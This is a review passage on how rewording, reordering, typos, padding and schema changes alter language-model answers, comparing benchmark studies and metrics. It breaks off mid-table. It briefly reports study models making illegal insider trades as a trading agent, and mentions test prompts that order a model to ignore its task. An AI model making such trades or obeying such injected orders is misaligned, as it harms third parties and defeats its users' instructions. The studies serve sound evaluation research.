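# Which changes of wording and form make language models reason wrongly, and whether paraphrase and schema changes do the most damage

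## What it means for an answer to survive a change of wording or form

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that continues a given passage. The continuation may be a prose answer, code or a database query. Researchers judge such models mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Each question normally appears in a single wording, but almost any question could be reworded, reordered or laid out differently without changing the correct answer. Models often answer the changed version differently. Researchers have found this in arithmetic, logic, general knowledge, programming and database work, but they disagree about which changes do the most harm and what the failures reveal.

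An *answer-preserving change* is an edit to a question or its materials that leaves the correct answer the same, or changes it in a way known in advance. For the first case, which is more common, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) requires that the edit not alter the expected answer or remove information needed to reach it. *Invariance* means giving the same answer, or an equivalent one, to every version that has the same correct answer. For example, "29" and "twenty-nine pencils" are equivalent.

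### One problem in eight versions

The seven rewrites below all start from this word problem: "Maya buys 3 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 12 pencils. She gives 7 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left?" The answer is 3 × 12 − 7 = 29 pencils, and it stays the same in every rewrite, except that the noun changes in the renamed one.

| Class of change | What the edit touches | The pencil problem afterwards |
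|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Words, grammar or both | After buying three packs of a dozen pencils, Maya handed seven of the pencils to her brother. What number remains with her? |
| Reordering | The order of facts, sentences or answer options | Each box holds 12 pencils. Maya buys 3 boxes of pencils. She gives 7 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left? |
| Renaming | Names of people, objects or symbols | Tomasz buys 3 crates of valves. Each crate holds 12 valves. He gives 7 valves to his neighbour. How many valves does he have left? |
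| Formatting | Layout, spacing, capitals, punctuation | The same sentences as a bulleted list, with the question on its own line |
| Added irrelevant text | Nothing in the original; a sentence with no bearing on the answer joins it | "Her brother is 9 years old," just before the question |
| Schema change | Names or arrangement of tables, columns or tool fields | The facts sit in a database, and the column `boxes` becomes `box_count` |
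| Representation change | The notation that carries the problem | What does `print(3 * 12 - 7)` display? |

In the database version, suppose a table called `purchases` has the columns `buyer`, `boxes`, `pencils_per_box` and `given_away`, and a single row: Maya, 3, 12, 7. The model receives the table's structure and the question, and has to write a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A correct query computes `boxes * pencils_per_box - given_away` for Maya's row, which gives 29. If someone renames the columns, the query must use the new names. If someone moves the number of pencils Maya gave her brother into a second table, the query must join the two tables, which is more work. A correct query still returns 29 in both cases, but its text has changed, so a test that compared queries as text would mark it as a failure.

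Some edits change the answer predictably. If Maya buys 4 boxes, the answer should rise by 12, to 41. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use one notation for both kinds of edit, with *f* for the model and *g* for the edit. Invariance requires f(g(x)) = f(x) for every question x. *Equivariance* requires f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the matching change to the answer (here, "add 12"). *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) separates new names from new numbers because they test different things. Renaming the variables tests whether a model can keep track of which unfamiliar name plays which role, while new numbers test whether it can apply the same solution plan in a new setting.

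Research groups classify these edits differently. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026), a study of models that work through a task in several steps, treats paraphrase and synonym swaps as edits to "meaning-bearing" words, and reordering, formatting and irrelevant sentences as changes of presentation. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) groups paraphrase with reordering, as structural changes. Tran's *perturber* (2026), a catalogue of 68 edits in 11 families, groups synonyms with typing errors, as word-level noise. Romanou and colleagues also have a group for typos and split words, but they count word substitution as a kind of paraphrase. They have separate groups for stray characters around the question and for added context such as a persona. A finding that "paraphrase" ranks high or low in one of these schemes therefore does not directly apply to another.

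### Three meanings of "schema"

"Schema" here means the declared structure of the data or tools a model works with. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) uses the word this way in comparing the queries that models write for databases that hold the same data in different arrangements. A tool's schema lists the names and fields a model must fill in to call a piece of outside software, and is often written in JSON Schema. Tran's catalogue includes a family of edits to tool schemas, such as reordering the fields, that don't change which inputs are valid.

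Some people also use the word more loosely for changes to a problem's format, such as replacing a paragraph with a table. In the terms above, that is a formatting change if only the layout changes and a representation change if the notation changes.

Cognitive psychologists use "schema" in another sense, to mean a mental template that sorts experience into categories. In research on word problems, according to *Developing Problem-Solving Expertise for Word Problems*, schematic knowledge lets a solver identify a problem's type and so choose a method. A pupil who sees the pencils and thinks "work out a total, then take some away" is using such a schema. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) applies the idea to language models. It interprets their errors on awkwardly built sentences as failures of "schema alignment", in which the question's surface wording does not trigger the right template, although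 the model can solve the problem in a more familiar form.

The different senses of "schema" are easy to confuse. A background passage in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* (2026) uses the word in discussing human mental frameworks, schema-like structures inside models, and the writing of SQL. The distinction matters for deciding which changes do the most damage, because an experimenter can edit a database schema and count the resulting errors, whereas a mental template is a proposed explanation of why some edit did damage. Evidence that models match problems to templates is therefore not evidence that renaming columns causes errors.

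### Testing without an answer key

A tester can check whether an answer survives an edit without knowing the right answer. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) applies this idea to software whose output is hard to check. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. Suppose the program reports a distance of 34 from *c* to *a*. In a large network, confirming that no shorter path exists is about as hard as the original problem. But if every link runs in both directions, the distance from *a* to *c* must also be 34, so the tester can swap the two points and run the program again. If the distances differ, at least one run was wrong. Another example, a reordering in the sense of the table above, swaps two equations in a system of linear equations, which should leave the solution unchanged.

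This procedure is called *metamorphic testing*, and the expected link between the outputs is a *metamorphic relation*. The method came into language processing partly through CheckList, a set of testing tools. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which included invariance tests, in which an edit should leave the output unchanged, and directional tests, in which the output should move in a stated direction or not at all. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not change whether a program rates the tweet as positive or negative. Adding "You are lame." should not make the rating more positive. Google's commercial service for rating sentiment failed 20.8 percent of the tests that switched locations. That figure is out of date because it describes a special-purpose classifier from 2019, but this form of test is still used.

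In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) use relations which state that if inputs are related in a given way (for example, one is a paraphrase of the other), the outputs must be related in a corresponding way (for example, they are the same). They collected 191 such relations from 44 earlier papers and ran 36 of them on three models. In one case, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and it answered "neutral" for the original and "entailment" for a paraphrase. The contradiction revealed the fault without anyone labelling the correct answer, so a tester can apply the same relation to as much text as is available.

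Invariance tests cannot detect a model that is consistently wrong. A model that answers 30 to every version of the pencil problem would pass every test, even though 30 is the wrong answer. A contradiction shows that something failed, but not which answer was wrong. Some contradictions are also not the kind of model fault the tests are meant to detect. Cho and colleagues judged only about 60 percent of the violations they inspected to be real faults. A rewrite may have changed the meaning of the question, and *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that some models change their answers about as often when asked the identical question again as when the answer options are reordered.

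### Counting the failures

Three measures recur in the research, and they can give conflicting results on the same data. Suppose there are N questions, each with an original version, numbered 0, and k edited versions, numbered 1 to k. Let $a_i^j$ be the model's answer to version j of question i, and let $c_i^j$ equal 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

The *accuracy drop* is accuracy on the original questions minus accuracy on the changed ones:

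$$\text{accuracy drop} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i^0 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i^1$$

The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the answer differs between the two versions, whether or not either answer is right:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a_i^1 \neq a_i^0\right]$$

The *full-consistency rate* is the share of questions that the model gets right in every version:

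$$\text{full-consistency rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{j=0}^{k} c_i^j$$

Only the flip rate can be measured without an answer key. When an edit changes the correct answer in a known way, an answer counts as a flip if it differs from the expected new answer.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. After a paraphrase, 5 of its right answers become wrong and 5 of its wrong answers become right.

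| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 65 | 5 |
| Wrong before | 5 | 25 |

Accuracy is 70 percent before and after, so the accuracy drop is zero, but at least 10 answers have flipped. The drop misses these flips because gains cancel losses. The true number of flips may be higher, because the model may have given different wrong answers to some of the 25 questions it got wrong both times. If it did so on 8 of them, the flip rate is 18 percent. The full-consistency rate over the two versions is 65 percent. In general, if L right answers are lost, G are gained and W wrong answers change to other wrong ones, out of N questions, the accuracy drop is (L − G)/N and the flip rate is (L + G + W)/N.

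Real models change their answers in ways that accuracy doesn't show. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave paraphrased questions to 13 models and compared each model's result on the original wording with its most common result across the versions. For one small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of factual knowledge, was 16.9 percent by either count, but the result differed on 23.12 percent of the questions. Some of those differences may be between a wrong answer and no answer, since the grading had a separate category for questions the model declined, but none of them changed the accuracy score. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), W explains why two models that flipped at nearly the same rate, about 19.5 percent, lost different amounts of accuracy. One lost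 8 points and the other 6, because the second more often swapped one wrong label for another.

The full-consistency rate is the strictest of the three. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked 350 logic questions in five versions each. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 percent of the originals correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3 percent of the questions. The rate depends heavily on the number of versions. A model that is right 97 percent of the time on each version, with independent errors, would be right on all five for about 86 percent of questions and on all ten for about 74 percent. Full-consistency rates from studies with different numbers of versions are therefore not comparable, even when the models are the same.

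The same name can also refer to different measures in different papers. Faghih and colleagues use "flip rate" for, among other things, the share of originally correct answers that paraphrasing turns wrong. In the worked example, that share is 5 out of 70, or about 7 percent, while the definition above gives at least 10 percent.

### The claim and what would count against it

The claim has two parts, and either could be true without the other. The first is that paraphrase and schema changes cause more failures than the other classes of change. The second is that such failures show that models rely on a question's wording and form instead of its meaning.

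Part one has evidence on both sides. Zhang and Guo found that rewording changed models' answers more often than changes of presentation did, while Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases did comparatively little harm and typing errors did more. But Zhang and Guo counted how often answers changed, and Romanou and colleagues measured lost accuracy. These measures can differ widely, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

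A fair test would apply several classes of change to the same questions and models and score the results with one measure. Part one fails if reordering, renaming, formatting or irrelevant text does as much damage as paraphrase and schema changes. It also fails if those two no longer do more damage than the rest once the testers discard faulty rewrites and subtract the answer changes that come from asking the same question again. Part one can also be half wrong, since paraphrase might do the most damage while renamed columns do none, or the other way round. A schema change that forces a longer query may do damage only because it makes the task harder.

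Part two depends on the idea of a *surface cue*, a feature of the wording or layout that usually goes with an answer but does not determine it. In the pencil problem, the word "left" is a cue for subtraction. The same cue is misleading in "Maya has 29 pencils left after giving away 7. How many did she have at first?" The answer is 36, but a solver who subtracts on seeing "left" will say 22. Part two predicts this kind of error, in which the wrong answer is the one the cue suggests.

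Many studies offer much less than that. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two models lost 6 to 10 points of accuracy on reworded questions from ARC, a benchmark of school science, and interprets the loss as a sign that they depend on surface form. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) treats lower scores on edited benchmarks as a robustness problem and mentions overfitting to public datasets as one cause. A drop in accuracy is consistent with those readings, but it could also mean that the reworded questions are harder to follow, in which case a careful human reader would slow down or make mistakes too.

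*The interaction of linguistic and arithmetic factors affects adult performance* found that adults took longest over subtraction problems that turned verbs into nouns and used a keyword suggesting the wrong operation. Other features of the text also affected them, which the paper interprets as evidence that they were picturing the situation rather than matching keywords to templates. So someone can be sensitive to wording and still understand the problem. It would count against part two if models' errors were concentrated on the versions that people also find hard, and if their wrong answers did not follow the cue when an experimenter moved it.

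## Studies that compare many kinds of change side by side

Two large studies from 2026 each applied several classes of change to one set of questions and models, and they appear to disagree about which does the most damage. Zhang and Guo found that rewording did, while Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found that typing errors and stray punctuation did. Much of the conflict arises because the two studies edited different things and counted different things.

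### Rewording against reordering, layout and irrelevant text

Zhang and Guo made five variants of each question. A language model wrote two of them, one by paraphrasing the whole question and the other by replacing two or three common verbs or adjectives with synonyms. Fixed rules produced the other three. One rule reordered the statements, one set them out as a list with the question on its own line, and one inserted an irrelevant sentence from a fixed pool.

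The questions came from three sets: GSM8K, which contains school word problems like the one about Maya's pencils; MATH, which contains competition problems; and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Ten models answered the questions using two methods. In chain-of-thought, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. In ReAct, it alternates between reasoning and actions, reading the result of each action before continuing. This gave 60 combinations of model, question set and method, called cells. Eight more cells, set up to compare paraphrase writers, brought the total to 68. Each cell had 20 to 50 original questions, and the models answered about 11,150 variants in all.

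For each cell, the study computed a flip rate F for every kind of edit, averaged the rates for the two rewording edits, and subtracted the average for the other three:

$$\Delta = \frac{F_{\text{paraphrase}} + F_{\text{synonym}}}{2} - \frac{F_{\text{reorder}} + F_{\text{format}} + F_{\text{irrelevant}}}{3}$$

If a model's flip rates were 40 and 30 percent for the rewordings and 15, 10 and 20 percent for the rest, Δ would be 35 − 15 = 20 points. The subtraction also largely cancels the noise from a model sometimes changing its answer when asked the identical question again, since that noise occurs under every kind of edit and raises both averages.

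Bigger edits might do more harm whatever their kind. To control for this, Zhang and Guo measured the size of each edit as the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to the length of the text. Formatting edits averaged 0.078 on this scale, against 0.257 for synonyms, 0.284 for reordering, 0.480 for paraphrase and 0.485 for irrelevant sentences. They sorted each cell's variants into ten bins by size, kept equal numbers of rewordings and other edits in each bin, and computed Δ again. The average gap rose only slightly, from 18.90 to 19.69 points, and it was positive in 64 of the 68 cells. Three other measures of size, based on shared words, similarity of meaning and change in length, gave gaps between 18.9 and 20.9 points.

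Even when edits are matched by size, some are more likely than others to change the question by accident. A model that paraphrases "3 boxes of pencils, 12 in each" can produce "3 boxes with 12 pencils in all", a modest edit that changes the answer, whereas a rule that moves sentences around cannot alter what they state. A second model screened the paraphrases and synonym swaps for such errors, while the rule-made variants only had to keep every number, unit and question word. The reliability of the 19.69-point figure therefore depends on the quality of the rewriting and the screening.

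### How firm the 19.69-point gap is

Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, wrote the paraphrases, and the larger Qwen2.5-7B screened them. Zhang and Guo also had other models write paraphrases for eight cells. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote them, mostly the same cells showed large gaps (a correlation of 0.79). When MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a model from another family, wrote them, the correlation fell to 0.34, which for only eight cells is indistinguishable from no relation. Which cells look fragile therefore depends partly on which model writes the paraphrases.

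Qwen models also account for much of the average gap. All 68 cells average 19.69 points, but the 48 without Qwen models average 11.10, so the 20 Qwen cells must average about 40. Only two of the ten models are Qwen models, but they supply nearly a third of the cells because all eight extra cells used them. Poor paraphrases alone cannot explain so large a difference between families, since the other models answered variants written by the same small model and showed a gap about a quarter as large.

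The study then tested an eleventh model, Qwen2.5-14B, with 200 questions per cell. Zhang and Guo had predicted in advance that the gap would appear where a capable model is given a task within its ability, which here meant GSM8K and HotpotQA. The gap was positive in three of those four cells but averaged only 1.08 points, far below the average of about 40 for the model family's other cells. The paper combines the four new cells with 12 earlier ones and reports a gap of 10.0 points for the favourable group, but the earlier cells averaged 13.0 and account for nearly all of it.

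Of the 28 earlier cells that the study used for this prediction, 14 had a positive gap (10 of the 12 favourable cells and 4 of the other 16). In the main result, 64 of 68 cells had one, so the effect is much less regular in the smaller set. If the 28 cells are among the 68, the two counts cannot come from the same estimates.

Judging was another source of doubt. MiMo-V2.5-Pro re-examined 1,486 of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Under the second judge, rewording did more harm in only 20 of 36 cells.

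The best remaining evidence is the 11-point gap across eight models from six other families. It suggests that rewording flips more answers than reordering, layout changes and irrelevant sentences do on average, but it does not show that rewording flips more than each of the three separately. The largest single test, on the eleventh model, found almost no difference.

### What happens inside the reasoning

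Zhang and Guo also compared written reasoning step by step in 1,800 runs of Qwen2.5-14B. After a paraphrase or synonym swap, the model's first step stayed about as close to the original run as it did after the other edits. From the second step on, its reasoning was less similar to the original run than after the other edits, by 5.6 points at step two, 9.3 at step three and 8.8 at step four. Once a run had diverged, it also stayed off the original path an average of 0.17 steps longer. Zhang and Guo call this pattern "stealth divergence" because someone watching only the model's first action would see nothing wrong.

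Some of this drift is expected even when the reasoning is sound. Given a question about "packs of a dozen", a model will write about packs and dozens, which looks less like the original text even if it still computes 3 × 12 − 7. On this model the answers differed little between the two kinds of edit, so most of the extra drift evidently did no harm. Across the ten original models, rewording lengthened the divergence by 0.38 of a step on GSM8K but made no clear difference on MATH or HotpotQA. The traces show that rewording changes how a model writes out its reasoning, but they are weak evidence about why its answers go wrong.

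### Typing errors and padding against paraphrase

Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and six models with downloadable weights from the Llama and Qwen families. The questions came from six multiple-choice benchmarks that range from school science to graduate-level science and formal logic. The study applied 15 edits in four groups:

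- Six word-level edits add typos, delete common function words, merge or split words, or insert extra spaces.
- Three padding edits put five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the question.
- Three edits add context: a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement.
- Three paraphrases change the vocabulary, the grammar, or whatever the writer likes.

GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and human raters gave them one of the top two grades on a five-point scale about 98 percent of the time. The table shows the accuracy drop in points for the most damaging edit in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples.

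| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Mean of the six downloadable models | 8.22 | 11.30 | 4.09 | 0.52 |

Comparing groups by their worst edit makes a high figure more likely for word-level noise, because that group has six edits and the others have three each. When all the edits in each group are averaged, noise still did the most damage to Claude Opus 4.5, lowering accuracy by 3.2 points. Added context lowered it by 1.0 points and paraphrase by 0.1, while padding raised it by 0.2 and so fell from second place to last. For GPT-5, paraphrase did almost as much damage as noise on average, with losses of 5.0 and 5.5 points.

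GPT-5 is also unusual in losing a similar amount, between 3.5 and 5.7 points, on ten of the 12 edits other than padding. Putting spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 3.68 points, compared with 0.19 for Claude Opus 4.5. Such similar losses from such different edits suggest a common cause, perhaps the low reasoning setting, more than a particular weakness to paraphrase. The loss also varied a lot between benchmarks, and the 95 percent interval for the paraphrase figure runs from 0.69 to 12.35 points.

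The study's clearest failures come from padding, because putting five quotation marks at each end of a question cannot make it harder to understand. This padding cut the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 43.48 to 21.87 percent. Quotation marks were the most harmful padding for five of the six downloadable models, while spaces and line breaks often had little effect. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 1.46 points when spaces surrounded the question.

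Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations for the small paraphrase losses. Models may be more robust to free rewording than to noise, or paraphrasing by a language model may make the questions easier, either because it puts unusual phrasing into standard language or because models handle model-written text better. The results on Llama 3.1 fit the second explanation, since both sizes of the model scored 1.8 to 3.2 points higher on every kind of paraphrase than on the originals. If standardising the language helps but rewording itself does harm, the two effects could offset each other and leave a net loss near zero. An experiment to separate them would need paraphrases written by people, or deliberately awkward ones.

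Putting worked examples before the question also changed the effect of paraphrase. With the examples, paraphrase lowered the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by up to 4.25 points, although it had raised the score without them. The loss for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.60 to 3.15 points. The finding that paraphrase does little harm therefore holds best for questions asked without worked examples.

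Noise did a different kind of damage on tasks without answer options. On HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, word-level noise cut the score of the largest Qwen model tested from 37.20 to 0.92 percent. The model copied the noise into its programs, for instance by splitting the variable name `number` into `numbe r`, so code with the right logic would not run. On GSM8K, padding cut the same model's score from 65.05 to 20.47 percent, while Llama 3.3 lost only 4.52 points. Qwen's starting score is suspiciously low, however, because Faghih and colleagues measured 94.2 percent for the same model on a large sample of GSM8K. The test set-up may have lowered the score substantially even before any padding. The published breakdown for these two tasks has no figures for paraphrase.

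### How much of a score depends on the version of the question

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the unevenness in a model's results comes from the questions and how much from their form. Let $Y_{ij}$ equal 1 if the model answers version j of question i correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar{Y}_i$ be its average over all versions of question i. The total variance then splits into two parts:

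$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i\left(\bar{Y}_i\right)}_{\text{differences between questions}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Var}_j\left(Y_{ij}\right)}_{\text{differences between versions}}$$

In a simple example, a model answers two questions, each written in four versions. It gets all four versions of the first question right and two versions of the second. Its average scores on the two questions are 1 and 0.5, which have a variance of 0.0625. The variance across versions is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, an average of 0.125. The total variance is 0.1875, and differences between versions account for two-thirds of it.

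The real share was about half for most of the downloadable models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once, so any random change of answer counts as an effect of the version. The overestimate may be small at the least random settings, since models in *FormInv* (2026), a test of paraphrased theorems, gave almost the same answers every time they saw an identical prompt. The share also pools all 15 edits, so a model that often fails because of quotation marks can have as high a share as one that fails on every paraphrase. It is therefore evidence that form matters, but it can't identify which change matters most.

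### Why the two studies disagree

Zhang and Guo counted every changed answer, while Romanou and colleagues measured accuracy, in which gains offset losses. The difference matters especially for paraphrase, because a new wording can make a question clearer as well as less clear. When Faghih and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 by its most common result across paraphrases of each GSM8K question, its accuracy rose by 1.5 points, although 12.7 percent of the results had changed. Typing errors seldom make a question clearer, so fewer gains offset their losses. About 21 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's original answers were wrong, which left plenty of room for paraphrase to correct some answers while making others wrong.

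Using different models to write the paraphrases probably widened the gap between the two studies' results. Faulty rewrites by a three-billion-parameter model would raise the flip rate that Zhang and Guo measured. In the other study, GPT-4o's fluent rewrites may have reduced the accuracy loss by making some questions easier. Neither study had people paraphrase the same questions for comparison.

The edits also barely overlap. Zhang and Guo did not test typing errors or padding, and Romanou and colleagues did not report on reordered facts or irrelevant sentences. Zhang and Guo found paraphrase more damaging than reordering, layout changes and irrelevant text, while Romanou and colleagues found it less damaging than typos and quotation marks. Both can be right if paraphrase falls in the middle. The studies agree where their tests are most alike. Spaces around punctuation, a light layout change,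 hurt six of the eight models in the Meta study less than a paraphrase that altered the grammar did. The differences were mostly under 1.2 points, so the studies agree on direction but not on size.

Another comparison supports the high rank of typing errors. In a preview of his catalogue of edits, Tran reports average losses of 2.30 points for realistic typos and 1.88 for repeated letters on 1,172 school science questions. The losses were smaller for replacing words with similar-looking ones (0.85 points) and adding extra spaces (0.34).

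The form of the answer explains less than it first appears to. The Meta study scored only the letter a model chose, but its instructions let models reason first, so the contrast with GSM8K is not simply between quick guesses and careful reasoning. A list of options can still help a model correct a mistake, because a model that reaches a number not on the list has a reason to try again, and GSM8K has no such list. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also made little difference. With Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the average loss caused by typos, deleted function words and extra spaces from 2.79 to 2.38 points. That comparison left out paraphrase, which might behave differently over a long chain of steps.

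Finally, the edits differ in size. By default, the Meta study gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, which produces far more typos than most people make. Fewer typos did less damage, so where typos rank depends on how many the experimenter adds.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, graded each kind of edit on a five-level scale. The study expanded 100 school word problems into 4,473 tests and ran them on four models. For paraphrase, noise, formatting and two kinds of added text, the level depended on the share of characters that had changed, regardless of the level the writer had intended. The study looked for a collapse point, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80 percent of the model's original score. The stronger models performed well under paraphrase, noise and formatting changes. GPT-4o-mini collapsed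 on added context that had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

All four models collapsed when the question came with conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore the task. This reflects a weakness in deciding which instruction to follow, so it is weak evidence about sensitivity to wording. The collapse point is also a coarse measure. A model that starts at 95 percent can lose 18 points without reaching it, so paraphrase losses as large as any in the Meta study could occur without a collapse.

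### Similarity to a model answer, and consistency across four forms

de Zarzà and colleagues applied seven edits to 19 science and mathematics problems and ran them on seven models, with the unedited problem as a baseline. Paraphrase did not stand out. The most harmful edit was a "contrastive" one, which adds a comparison with another scenario or a common misconception. It lowered the scores of every model, by between 0.088 and 0.449 on a scale where a perfect match scores 1. But the study itself describes this edit as not strictly meaning-preserving, and included it as a stress test. Among the edits that do preserve meaning, reordering the facts did notable harm to some models, lowering the score of DeepSeek-R1 by 0.171 and that of gpt-oss-20b by 0.270. Setting the problem in an academic or business context made little difference to most of them.

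These scores measure how closely a response resembles a reference solution, not whether it is correct. A program converted both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compared the lists. A response that ends in "30 pencils" can score almost as well as one that ends in "29 pencils", and a correct solution that uses an unusual method can score poorly. Each model also answered each version only once, with some randomness switched on, and had to stop after 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a model that reasons at length could be cut off before reaching an answer. With 19 problems, a few such cut-offs could make models appear sensitive to order. The study gives a reason to test reordering properly, but it is weak evidence that reordering does more damage than paraphrase.

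*InvariantBench*, by Wasi, Khan and colleagues, tests 15 models on a much larger set of problems. It has 1,200 problems, each written in four equivalent forms, and covers 12 kinds of invariance. Strong models lost 1 to 5 percent of their accuracy on the changed forms, and smaller ones lost more than 10 points. The full-consistency rate was below 5 percent for most models and above 48 percent for the best, while people scored above 98 percent.

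The low rates reflect ability as well as consistency. If the rate counts problems answered correctly in all four forms, a rate below 5 percent means at least one error on 95 percent of the problems. At least 95 of every 400 answers are then wrong, which caps average accuracy at about 76 percent, so the problems must have been hard for many of these models in any form. The human result is more relevant to the second part of the claim, about surface cues. People kept their answers constant across the forms, so the changes did not confuse careful readers, and greater difficulty for everyone cannot explain the models' failures. These figures pool all 12 kinds of invariance, so they cannot show which kind causes the most errors. Gu and Chen did compare their edits, and in their tests, built from logical operations, added negations caused more inconsistency than surface rephrasing.

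### Wording against tool names in agents' decisions

None of the rankings so far includes a schema change. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, by Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), provides a ranking that includes a small one. They used a scripted scenario in which a model acts as a trading agent and may commit illegal insider trading. They varied seven features of the script, one at a time: the wording and sentence structure, the formatting, the names of the tools the agent could call, and the names of the agent, its manager, the company and the traded stock. The decision and its trade-offs stayed the same. They ran each model 300 times on each version.

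The study measured effects with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the decision is unrelated to the version and 1 when the version fully determines it. Averaged over the four models that ever made the illegal trade, wording and sentence structure scored above 0.53. Formatting and the company name scored between 0.20 and 0.25. The names of the tools, the agent, the manager and the stock scored lowest, between 0.11 and 0.16. On this evidence, paraphrasing affects the decision far more than renaming tools does.

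Mistral Small 3.2 was a large exception to that average. Changes to tool names and to wording caused its largest swings, with rates of illegal trading that differed by 55 to 61 points between versions. Rewording alters the entire script, while renaming a tool alters only a few words, and Libert and colleagues note that effects tended to grow with the number of words changed. They did not match edits by size, so the result cannot show that rewording does more harm per word changed. The only schema changes they tested were to tools' names, not to the fields a model has to fill in.

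Three other models, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, never made the illegal trade in 27,000 runs with altered scripts. They may be firmly disposed against it, or they may have learned to recognise this published scenario in training. Libert and colleagues therefore wrote three new dilemmas with no agreed right answer and gave nine models five complete rewrites of each. The share of runs in which a model took a given action differed by up to 99 percentage points between rewrites of the same dilemma. For eight of the nine models, it differed by more than 50 points on at least one dilemma.

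These swings are much larger than the paraphrase losses on benchmarks. But a dilemma with two defensible options can leave a model nearly undecided, so that a slight change in wording decides its choice, while a word problem has one answer fixed by the facts. The results show that wording can determine what an agent does, but they are not drops in accuracy and so can't be added to a ranking of reasoning errors.

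### Rank orders by study

The table lists the changes in each study from most to least damaging. A plus sign joins changes that a study reports as one group or does not clearly separate.

| Study | What it scored | Order, from most to least damage | Main limit on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Guo | Flip rate | Paraphrase + synonyms; reordering + formatting + irrelevant text | Gap of 19.69 points overall, but 11.10 outside the Qwen family and 1.08 in the favourable cells of the held-out model |
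| Romanou and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | Accuracy drop | Word-level noise; padding; added context; paraphrase | Uses the worst edit in each group; by group averages, padding comes last |
| Romanou and colleagues, GPT-5 | Accuracy drop | Word-level noise; paraphrase; added context; padding | Minimal reasoning; noise and paraphrase nearly tie on average |
| Romanou and colleagues, six downloadable models | Accuracy drop | Padding; word-level noise; added context; paraphrase | Paraphrases by GPT-4o may make questions easier |
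| Tran | Accuracy drop | Typos; repeated letters; similar-looking words; extra spaces | One benchmark; no figure for paraphrase |
| Golsefid | Accuracy by size of edit | Conflicting instructions; paraphrase + noise + formatting (stronger models) | Collapse point misses moderate losses |
| de Zarzà and colleagues | Similarity to a reference solution | Contrastive text; reordering (some models); academic + business framing | 19 problems; does not score correctness |
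| Libert and colleagues | Change in an agent's decision | Wording; formatting + company name; tool names + other names | One scenario, four models; edits differ in size |
| Wasi and colleagues | Accuracy drop and full-consistency rate | No order: the figures pool 12 kinds of invariance | Shows the overall loss only |

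## Experiments that only reword the question

Most of the comparisons above combine the effects of new words and new grammar. Zhang and Guo, for instance, averaged results for paraphrases of whole questions with results for synonym swaps. Experiments that change only the wording can show which of the two does the damage. So far, the most likely cause is replacing technical names, though some of the apparent failures come from faulty paraphrases.

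### Synonyms against grammar

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) ran 23 models on two altered versions of three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. For SQuAD, the model must give an answer that appears word for word in a Wikipedia passage. For AMEGA, it writes free-form answers about clinical cases, which another model grades against medical guidelines.

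For the synonym version, Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each item under instructions to keep its meaning and leave specialist terms alone. For the grammatical version, a parser found the main parts of each sentence, and fixed rules determined which of eight rearrangements the sentence allowed. One rearrangement turns an active sentence into a passive one, and another turns "gave her brother the pencils" into "gave the pencils to her brother". The same Llama model then made one of the allowed changes, keeping the original words as far as possible.

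| Benchmark and score | Average loss from synonyms | Average loss from grammar |
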